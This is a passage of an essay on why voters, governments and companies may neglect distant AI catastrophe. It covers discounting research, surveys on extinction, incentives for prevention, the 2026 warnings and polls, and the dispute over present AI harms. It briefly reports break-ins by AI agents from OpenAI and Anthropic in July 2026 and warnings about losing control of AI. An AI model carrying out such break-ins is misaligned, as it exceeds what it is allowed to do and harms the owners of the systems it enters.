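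Most of the evidence supports the sign effect, but not all of it. *Gain-loss asymmetry in neural correlates of temporal discounting* describes a small study in which people discounted losses much more steeply than gains, and individual rates for losses ranged from 0.01 to 10 a month. The sign effect is therefore a tendency with many individual exceptions.

Dread is one likely cause. In *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (1987), the economist George Loewenstein points out that people save an expensive bottle of champagne because they enjoy looking forward to it, but bring forward a visit to the dentist so they can stop worrying about it. *Pain Now or Later* also reports that people generally prefer to have an unpleasant event now rather than later.

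Dread also seems to be stronger than pleasant anticipation. *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences* (2026) gives two reasons. A loss of $100 may feel as bad as a gain of $200 feels good, so people have more to dread before a loss than to enjoy before a gain of the same size. Waiting for something good, such as a holiday, is also partly frustrating, while waiting for an electric shock is simply unpleasant.

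These findings may not apply well to AI. People dread a fine or a dentist's appointment because they know it is coming, but someone who does not expect an AI catastrophe has no reason to dread one. In most of these experiments, people also say when they would prefer to suffer a loss, not what they would give up today to make it less likely. The sign effect therefore does not prove that people take distant dangers seriously, but it does make it hard to argue that a general indifference to the future leads them to neglect AI's dangers and not its benefits.

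### Distance and abstract thinking

Another explanation is construal-level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed. It holds that people think about distant things abstractly and near things concretely. A woman who will move house next year may think of starting a new life, but on the day before the move she thinks about boxes and tape. Something can be distant because it is far off in time or space, will happen to strangers, or is unlikely. For most people, an AI catastrophe is distant in several of these ways, while a chatbot that has just drafted their letter is not distant in any of them.

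The evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. In 2015 Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on how abstractly people think. Maier and colleagues later reanalysed this research and concluded that the effect was greatly exaggerated, because experiments that find an effect are more likely to be published than those that find none. Žeželj and Jokić repeated experiments on moral judgement in 2014 and found no consistent difference in how people judged acts in the near and the distant future.

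Even if people think more abstractly about distant events, they may not care less about them. The theory applies to both distant cures and distant catastrophes, so it might help explain why a present benefit attracts more attention than a future danger, but not why a future benefit would do so too.

Climate change is the usual example of a danger that people neglect because it seems remote. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, mention psychological distance among the explanations researchers have given for weak action on it. A British survey by Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon, a standard source for this idea, found that people who felt climate change was close to them were generally more concerned, but also that those who expected serious effects in poorer countries were more prepared to act. In a 2023 review, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute concluded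 that most people already see climate change as happening now and near them, and that making it seem closer does not reliably lead them to do more. If they are right, people can regard a danger as present and still do little about it.

### How bad people think extinction would be

People might neglect an existential catastrophe because they do not think it is much worse than other disasters. Schubert and colleagues tested this with a version of Parfit's comparison between peace and two wars. They randomly divided 1,251 British participants into five groups. The 257 people in one group ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether going from no deaths to 80% was worse than going from 80% to 100%.

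Only 23% of these participants thought the final step was worse. The share was higher in two groups that also read about humanity's long-term future. It was also higher in the other two groups, at 44% when the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people and 47% when it made people sterile without killing anyone. The researchers infer that people normally focus on the victims' suffering and death, and think more about the loss of the species when that suffering is less vivid.

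A second study, with 855 Americans, gave similar results except for sterility, where the increase was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers also questioned people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. Without any prompting about the future, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking thought the final step was worse. They may have taken up the cause because they already held this view, or they may have learned it from others in the movement.

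Most of the public is not making an arithmetic mistake, because anyone who cares mainly about the victims should think the first step worse, as with Parfit's two wars. The first step kills four times as many people as the second. The scenarios gave no dates, so the study shows how much people care about a lost future but not whether they discount delay.

People do think extinction matters. In another of Schubert and colleagues' surveys, 78% of 183 Americans said it would be bad, and on average they rated work to prevent it as more important than funding for education or health care. But their answers may have depended on how they were asked. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of Americans in one sample agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. A different sample,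 asked to rank it among eight issues, placed it sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

The median American participant put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. But when asked how high the chance would have to be for prevention to become the top priority, they gave median answers of 30% and 40%. The samples were small, with 185 Americans and 143 Chinese, and many people find probabilities difficult. Even so, a 5% chance of extinction is far from negligible, and it is surprising that the Americans' median threshold was six times as high.

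One possible reason is scope insensitivity, the tendency for people's concern to grow much more slowly than the size of a problem. In an American study from the early 1990s, people offered on average about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. They probably pictured one oil-soaked bird and offered money to relieve the feeling, regardless of how many birds were at risk.

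Coleman and colleagues tried to correct for this in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Half of them first said how likely a danger would have to be to become society's top priority if it would kill everyone in a city of one million. They then answered the same question about a danger to the whole world. Thinking about the city first lowered the median answer for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%. That is still high if priority should depend on the number of lives at stake. A 10% chance of losing the city means 100,000 expected deaths, and a danger to all 8 billion people reaches that number at a chance of 0.00125%.

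The change made no clear difference to priorities. Both groups then compared extinction prevention with five issues such as health care and education, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average was 0.54 for those who had not considered the city and 0.64 for those who had, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a further experiment, Coleman and colleagues spent 10 to 15 minutes teaching people to multiply the chance of a disaster by its size. Trained participants gave preventing extinction the same priority as untrained participants did, and their median estimate of its likelihood was 5%, compared with 12%. People who know that they neglect large numbers may therefore still rank problems as before. Coleman and colleagues suggest that they may care more about relieving present suffering, but the experiments did not test this properly.

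### Changing the date and changing the message

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran the most direct test of whether a later date makes people care less about AI. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions, including software engineering, teaching and nursing. The forecast date was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group received no forecast.

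Delay does not seem to be the main reason for people's calm. If it were, those given a forecast of 2026 should have worried most. Shorter timelines generally did not increase concern, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people given the shorter timelines were slightly more anxious, but that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing a job. Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that read a forecast and found them somewhat more worried about unemployment than the fourth group, which read none, but no more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

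Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. If so, the earlier dates made the danger seem nearer but also less likely, and these effects could cancel out. The result for 2060 is striking because a 45-year-old in 2024 would be 81 by then and probably retired. But people who read 2026 were not significantly less worried than those who read 2060, so the experiment does not show that a later date is more alarming. It was also about jobs rather than extinction, and AI has advanced a great deal since early 2024.

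In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested different dangers rather than different dates. The four researchers have an interest in campaigning. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public about AI, one for the campaign agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to take action, such as signing a petition, so each person saw every message about three times.

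Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest on average and came last or second to last in most age and voter groups, though people aged 18 to 24 placed them fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children, and use the resulting pressure to win laws, such as compulsory safety tests, that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that such campaigns might achieve only symbolic measures.

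The scores only compare the messages with each other, so a message can come last among 18 and still persuade many people. In several polls that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, about 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI. The wording also mattered, since one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme. Each theme had only three messages, so a better one about extinction might have changed the order.

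Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the low scores: people avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage most easily with things that affect them personally. They acknowledge having no direct evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The idea that reminders of death make people defensive is in doubt, because Many Labs 4, a joint replication by 21 laboratories, failed to reproduce one of the classic results supporting it.

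Timing may not be the only reason people worry more about harms to jobs and children than about extinction. They may also find these harms more believable and have a clearer idea of what to do about them. *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, from Neuroscience News, describes an experiment on more than 10,000 people that also found greater concern about present harms, and the same explanations could apply there.

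### Disbelief, powerlessness and delay

Researchers can distinguish people who doubt that something will happen from people who think it is far off by asking whether they expect it before asking when. In the Swedish survey by Fors Connolly and colleagues, about six people did not expect superintelligence beyond human control for every one who expected it in more than 20 years.

Older surveys about extinction in general give more support to the idea that people see the danger as distant. Schubert and colleagues cite two in which a slight majority thought humanity would never die out, and most of the others thought it would take at least 500 years. These answers are compatible with those in Coleman and colleagues' study, where the median participant gave a 5% chance of extinction this century, because a person can expect humanity to last for thousands of years and still see some chance of an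 early end. Such a person may think of the danger as belonging to the far future.

A sense of powerlessness could have the same effect as disbelief. Coleman and colleagues found that 92% of the Americans they asked thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction at least slightly. But a second sample rated governments' ability to reduce it meaningfully at 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a typical citizen's at 3.0. People who believe that only governments can help may decide that worrying is pointless, even if they think the danger is real and near. This explanation is plausible, but Coleman and colleagues did not test whether people who felt more capable gave the danger higher priority.

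An experiment could separate the three explanations by varying them independently. Participants would read about the same AI disaster with the same number of deaths, but the date would be either 2035 or 2065, the chance either 1% or 20%, and the available remedy either a law that would halve the risk or nothing that anyone knows of. That makes eight groups:

2 dates × 2 chances × 2 remedies = 8

The researchers would have to check that participants believed the date and the chance, because Menon and Zhang's early dates may have failed because participants didn't believe them. They could then measure how worried participants were and how much of a $10 payment each gave to a group working on AI safety, to see whether worry led to action. The remedy also needs to be something participants can influence, such as a bill before their own legislature, since a law whose fate they can't affect would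 not make them feel less powerless.

If delay matters, people should worry less and give less when the date is 2065, even when they accept the same chance and the same remedy. If disbelief matters more, raising the chance to 20% should have a larger effect than bringing the date forward by 30 years. If people feel powerless, the bill should increase donations even among those who are already worried. Comparing ages would also help, because someone who is 25 in 2026 will be 64 in 2065, while someone who is 75 will almost certainly be dead. If the later date had an effect only among older participants, that would suggest that they care less about what happens after their deaths, rather than that people in general are impatient.

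To explain why people treat benefits and dangers differently, researchers would also have to run the experiment with a cure that saves as many lives as the disaster would take. If the later date reduced support for the cure and for preventing the disaster by the same amount, delay could not explain the difference.

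## Political and commercial reasons for favouring the near term

Governments and companies can neglect a distant danger even when their voters and customers take it seriously. A minister who pays for prevention has to defend the cost at the next election, and if the prevention works, few people notice because the disaster never happens. A company that launches a product a year early earns an extra year's income, while people who own none of its shares bear most of any harm it causes. Ministers and directors don't have to be unusually impatient to respond to these incentives.

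### What voters reward

Some of the best evidence comes from floods and hurricanes, because researchers can compare government spending before and after them. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, matched federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness, such as flood defences, prevents about $15 of later damage. Yet this spending had no detectable effect on the vote for the president's party, whereas relief after a disaster increased it. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points.

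In the four years before the 2000 election, the government spent $34.50 per person on relief and $1.59 on preparedness. Another dollar per person for preparedness would have cost $291 million, and the net saving would have been:

$291 million × (15 − 1) = about $4.1 billion

The real saving would probably be somewhat smaller, because governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

Voters' impatience does not seem to be the cause. Relief paid in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief paid over the previous three years. Voters also did not reward preparedness projects that began and ended within one president's term, when it was clear who deserved the credit. Their response depended on who received the money. Payments to individuals, such as farmers who had lost their crops, won votes, but grants to towns for clearing debris did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness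 spending went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward that kind of spending.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the conclusion that voters care only about relief after a disaster. They argue that election results do not show what people want, because voters cannot reward a president for a levee they have not heard about. In two national surveys, they found that most Americans supported more spending on prevention even if it meant higher taxes, preferred it to relief, and said they would reward candidates more for it. People can exaggerate their public spirit in surveys, but American ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as other measures.

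The two studies are compatible if voters want prevention but seldom notice who provides it. The political system may also favour the present more than voters do because politicians misjudge what voters want. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

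Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas (2023), in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters*, asked more than 1,500 local politicians in Canada what to do about a failing bridge. In one version, the council could repair it in ten weeks, which would keep it open for another ten years, or accept five years of traffic jams to replace it with one that would last at least 60 years. Politicians who thought voters focused on the long term were more willing to choose the new bridge. An approaching election made no detectable difference. Politicians may assume that voters share their own views, so the study does not prove that beliefs about voters caused their choices. Of those asked, 48% thought voters leaned towards the short term and 35% towards the long term.

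AI safety work, like a levee, is at a political disadvantage because it protects everyone at once and people can't see the harm it prevents. Each user of a chatbot knows what they got from it, as does someone who receives a relief payment.

A disaster can make prevention popular, though often not for long. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the two main priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as their top concern. The questions differed slightly, and some people may have thought the repairs were going well. Healy and Malhotra recall that a hurricane in 1965 had also led to work on the levees, through a federal project due to finish in 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck.

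### Doubt about whether the benefits will arrive

People may also resist paying for a long-term policy because they do not believe the government will carry it through. *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) tested this in an experiment. According to an early version of the study, *Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), Americans read about a reform of Social Security, the public pension system, that would impose costs at once and bring benefits later. The researchers randomly varied when the benefits would arrive, and support fell as the delay grew.

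The fall in support depended on whether people trusted the government to use resources wisely. Those who did showed no detectable discounting, while those with little trust were very sensitive to when the benefits would arrive. Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence of impatience and concluded that much of the preference for the present comes from uncertainty about whether a policy will work and whether later governments will keep to it. A separate experiment, *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, found only a slight preference for policies with earlier rewards.

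A small amount of distrust can have a large effect over several terms of office. Suppose a policy costs 100 now and should bring benefits worth 200 in twenty years, and each of the next five governments has a 15% chance of abandoning it:

0.85⁵ × 200 = 89

Even a voter who gives the future full weight would reject the policy. If each government had a 5% chance of abandoning it, the benefits would be worth 155 on average, and the same voter would support it. In three later experiments, Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, found that support for such investments depended on whether the institutions in charge made the promises credible.

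Voters have reason to doubt that AI policy will last. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and President Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on his first day back in office. Someone may believe that AI is dangerous and still doubt that a law would survive the next election or that other countries would follow it. The promised cures are also uncertain, but companies can invest in them without voters' approval.

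### The tragedy of the horizon

Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, gave the best-known account of how short planning periods lead to neglect of distant dangers in a speech to insurers, *Breaking the Tragedy of the Horizon* (2015). He compared climate change with the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each one gets all the profit from an extra cow and bears only part of the damage. The herders can at least negotiate or divide the land, but many of the people who will suffer most from climate change are not yet there to negotiate, and the people causing the damage have no direct incentive to prevent it.

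Carney said that the catastrophic effects of climate change would come after the business cycle, the political cycle, and the period central banks have to consider. Banks set interest rates with the next two or three years in mind, and those responsible for financial stability look about a decade ahead. By the time climate change is a defining issue for them, he warned, it may be too late. Waiting also makes the remedy more expensive, because warming depends on total greenhouse gas emissions.

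His account fits AI less well than it fits climate change. Many forecasts for advanced AI fall within the next decade, and the AI Futures Project's date of 2027 falls within the current American presidential term. Short terms of office could explain why a government neglects a danger expected in 2060, but not why an official who expected a catastrophe in 2028 would ignore it.

Carney noted that insurers were among the first to take climate change seriously, because they pay for the damage. Insurance could also encourage caution about AI. If every AI company had to insure against break-ins like those of July 2026, careless companies would pay higher premiums. But insurance cannot cover extinction, because neither insurers nor claimants would survive.

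### Who gains and who bears the risk

The gains and risks of AI also fall on different people alive today. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a much larger one whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety law would cost five AI companies $2 billion each and cut every American's chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Using the Department of Transportation's figure of $11.8 million per life:

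benefit per person: $11.8 million ÷ 100,000 = $118

total benefit: $118 × 340 million = about $40 billion

total cost: 5 × $2 billion = $10 billion

The law's benefits are worth four times its cost. But each company stands to lose $2 billion if it passes, while each citizen stands to gain $118, which is probably less than the wages they would lose by taking a week off work to campaign for it.

People do organise when a burden falls heavily on particular places. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres, and even more opposed having one in their own community. According to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), data centres have also become a prominent issue in major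 midterm races.

The stock market creates another imbalance, because it lets investors profit today from gains they expect in the future. Someone who expects an AI company to make enormous profits in 2036 does not have to wait, since the share price already reflects what buyers expect. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Anthropic's planned listing could value the company at $2 trillion. The price does not reflect most of the harm a catastrophe would do, because shareholders can lose no more than their investment. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion could launch a system that would add $200 billion to its value but had a 1% chance of killing everyone:

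0.99 × $2.2 trillion = $2.178 trillion

The launch raises the company's expected value by $178 billion, even though its shares would be worthless after a catastrophe. The expected loss of life in the United States alone would be:

0.01 × 340 million × $11.8 million = about $40 trillion

Shareholders would be risking their own lives too, but that might not deter them. A person with $10 million in shares would gain about $890,000 on average, while a 1% chance of death costs $118,000 at the official figure. Rich people usually value their safety more highly than that, and directors may care about more than profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can legally weigh the public interest against the shareholders'. The calculation therefore shows only the financial incentive, which companies do not always follow.

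Competition gives even worried companies a reason to continue. If five companies each add one percentage point to the risk, a company that stops alone gives up its profits but cuts the risk only from 5% to 4%, and by less if its rivals take over its customers and staff. Governments reason the same way about other countries. Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage. A Utah science teacher quoted by the Los Angeles Times objected to this reasoning, which she summed up as "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

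AI companies have also spent more on politics as governments have started to consider regulation. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others backed a new campaign group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. That is more than Shulman and Thornley thought was being spent each year on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. But the industry is divided, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation.

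### From a safety summit to an impact summit

Governments have changed how they talk about AI since 2023. That November, Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Paris summit in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the New Delhi summit a year later was called the AI Impact Summit.

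In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Politicians can announce such an investment immediately and name the companies and places that will benefit, which they cannot do for a lower chance of catastrophe.

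Britain and the United States also renamed the institutes they had set up to test AI. In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

The new names are weak evidence that governments had lost interest in the gravest dangers. The British institute gave up work on bias and freedom of speech to concentrate on threats such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The American centre remained responsible for testing models for similar dangers. Britain also refused to sign the Paris declaration, partly because it thought the text contained too little about national security. One of New Delhi's seven working groups was still on safe and trusted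 AI. Governments were giving more prominence to growth and to threats from hostile people, and less to the possibility of developers losing control of their own systems.

### When the danger stopped seeming distant

The events of 2026 suggest what happens when people start to treat a distant danger as a near one. In March, few people seemed to be talking about the danger. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), a podcast episode description, recalls the open letter and draft laws of a few years earlier and says that people then moved on to using AI for work, school and birthday parties. The episode's guest still expected extinction, so the Centre had some reason to exaggerate the silence.

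The break-ins by AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic happened in July. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, announced that he had left Anthropic and wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Forlini (2026) reports in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that his post had more than 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon, putting the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and saying the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

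Researchers had given similar estimates for years. Axios attributes the shock partly to differences in how groups understand such numbers. Inside a laboratory, 10% can mean that people are very uncertain about an unprecedented technology, but the public heard it as a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had warned of a one in ten chance that its next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe.

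Within days, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down together, and Altman said he agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on superintelligence. Trump refused to slow development and called the warnings a "hoax". At the end of September, he and the heads of several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promise internal controls and outside audits.

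Polls from before and after the summer do not show a sudden rise in public concern. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found in late June, about two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The figure had been between 50% and 52% since 2023. It had risen sharply from 38% between December 2022 and August 2023, according to detailed results from Pew Research Center (2026). ChatGPT spread rapidly in those months, and prominent scientists warned of extinction, but the survey cannot show whether either contributed to the rise. Worry about jobs has kept growing. Pew Research Center's *More Americans think AI will take people's jobs than 2 years ago* (2026) reports that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024.

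Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides the clearest comparison, because it asked the same question in March and September. In September, 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The question was about daily life, so it could have missed a change in how people saw the risk of extinction.

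Several polls asked about extinction after Coxon's post, but their results depend heavily on the wording. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33% saw a "high risk" of extinction, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 73% for AI hacking secure computers. Without answers to the same questions from before July, it is impossible to tell how much these fears had grown.

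The public wanted more caution than the government offered. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, while 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. In a poll the Los Angeles Times reported in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, while just under half said the same of competing with China.

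These answers fit the idea that a political system can favour the near term more than its voters do. But people can support a law in a poll without caring enough to change their vote. Few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, so neither had much to fear from the issue. Trump's supporters were also less worried. About half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, compared with three-quarters of Democrats.

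### What caused the change

Attention to AI catastrophe clearly increased in September, but it is hard to say why. The break-ins happened in July, but the public argument became much louder only after Coxon's post two months later. Forlini suggests that the break-ins had prepared people for Coxon's warning by showing that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them. She also mentions anger about data centres and fear for jobs. The effects of these causes are hard to separate because they were all present at once, and no comparable country went through 2026 without them.

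Even if the warnings caused the change, they did more than make the danger seem closer. Coxon's post gave an early date, Hubinger's estimate made a catastrophe sound likely, and the break-ins made it easy to imagine, and any of these could have got people's attention. The differences between age groups do not settle the matter. Americans under 30 were more worried about the pace of AI than those over 60, as one would expect if people care most about dangers they will live to see. But almost everyone expects to live until 2030, and young people also have more of their working lives to lose to AI.

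The government's response is also hard to interpret, because new laws usually take more than a few weeks to pass. Experts called California's flood danger a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, but the state did not approve $4.1 billion for flood control until 2006, the year after Katrina. If attention to AI fades as attention to flood risk did in New Orleans, the voluntary accord may be the main result. A binding law in 2027 would suggest that the government was slow rather than unwilling.

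The Indian Express' *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, an opinion piece on Coxon's warning, argues that most people shrug at AI because they have lived for so long with nuclear weapons and rising seas. Polls count against this in the United States, where most people said they were worried. They could carry on with their lives because they felt they had no influence. A Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving lorries told the Los Angeles Times that he could do nothing to control AI.

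### Governments that do not believe the warnings

Governments may also ignore these warnings because they think them poorly supported or self-serving, rather than because they are short-sighted. In Paris, Vance said that when a large established company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. Strict rules can protect such a company by making competition too expensive for smaller rivals. In September 2026 some people dismissed Hubinger's statement as "fear marketing" by a company weeks away from selling its shares.

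The complaint about evidence is stronger. Forlini points out that Coxon named no dangerous project that regulators could stop and published no documents showing that managers had ignored a specific warning. The journalist Taylor Lorenz said that such vague fear would lead to "terrible policy". Still, a general warning can support general measures, such as compulsory testing by outsiders, which might produce the missing evidence.

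The charge of self-interest does not fit everyone who gave a warning. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks and has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%, left Google in 2023 to speak freely. Hubinger still works for Anthropic, but telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its future product could deter them, although it could also attract those who think anything so dangerous must be valuable. A warning can be true whatever the motives behind it, and companies that play down the danger have money at stake too. Americans seem able to distrust the companies and still take the danger seriously. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and almost as many were worried about human survival.

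A president might ignore a danger forecast for his own term because he does not believe the forecast. Trump may think a catastrophe is very unlikely, as the word "hoax" suggests, or he may think that a slowdown would not prevent it or that losing to China would be worse. An official who has looked at the evidence and concluded that a catastrophe is very unlikely is not neglecting the future, even if he is wrong.

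People tend to examine a claim more critically when accepting it would be bad for them, so short-term interests can lead them to doubt a danger as well as delay acting on it. One way to check for this bias is to see whether officials are equally sceptical of AI companies' forecasts of cures and growth. The fear of losing to China makes most sense if very powerful AI may arrive soon. Someone who believes that can consistently expect people to keep such systems under control, but can't dismiss the dangers as too distant to matter.

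## The objection that distant dangers distract from present harms

Some critics of the AI debate think that distant dangers receive too much attention. They say that warnings about extinction take attention and resources away from people whom AI is harming now. Many who make this distraction argument are as sceptical of the promised cures as of the predicted catastrophes, so they would leave the distant danger for later in order to deal with present harms rather than to enjoy present benefits.

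### Harms that AI already does

In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, not how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

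A year earlier, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Silva's *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites both studies among the documented harms of AI to Black people. In Scientific American's *Focus on AI’s real harms, not end-of-humanity hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender add that some employers use software to manage workers in ways that cheat them of wages.

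Nobody needs a forecast to establish these harms, and people already know how to reduce some of them. For example, a hospital can stop using predicted cost as a measure of illness.

### The case against talking about catastrophe

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied to the statement in which scientists and company leaders called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once. If they thought runaway AI was some way off and required an unpredictable scientific advance, harms that people could reduce straight away should have come first. Lazar and colleagues believed that most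 signatories thought runaway AI was some way off.

They also expected reckless or malicious use of AI to become dangerous long before any AI acted on its own. Rules designed for rogue AI could make this danger worse by giving more power to the companies that proposed them.

The argument from urgency leaves out lead time. A danger that is still years away can be urgent if preparing for it takes years. The argument was also stronger in 2023 than it is now. Someone who accepts Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade cannot dismiss the danger as distant. Lazar and colleagues could still ask why Hubinger continues to work for a company that is building the technology.

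The campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects to the way longtermists reason. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that they take long-term risks seriously. But they argue that anyone who multiplies a small chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people will always rank extinction above discrimination. Work on present and future harms could in theory complement each other, they say, but not while one way of reasoning always overrides the other. Some people who warn of extinction do talk like this. Silva quotes Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of AI, as saying that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter".

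This criticism is right about strong longtermism, but it does not apply to calculations that count only people now alive. If only they count, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves 8 expected lives, so a grant that could do that should go to correcting hospital software instead if that would save 100 lives. Loi and colleagues would still object that discrimination violates people's rights, and that benefits to others cannot make up for it.

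According to Swoboda and colleagues, Gebru, who worked on AI ethics at Google until 2020, regards the warnings as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. They report that she also asks why anyone should believe people who praised AI's potential and then switched to warning of its dangers. With the philosopher Émile Torres, she has traced much of the AI safety movement to ideas about intelligence that came from eugenics. An idea's history may help explain which harms its supporters overlook, but it does not settle whether the idea is true.

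Critics also charge that talk of catastrophe advertises the companies' products, because a system that could destroy the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. Hanna and Bender complain in Scientific American that much corporate AI research is unreliable and full of hype, citing a Microsoft paper that claimed to find "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. Loi and colleagues add that a warning about extinction costs a company nothing, since it keeps its profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if everyone dies. A law against discriminatory software would cost it money now. This explains why a company might prefer to talk about extinction, but acting on the warning can be expensive, as when OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up weeks of training in 2026.

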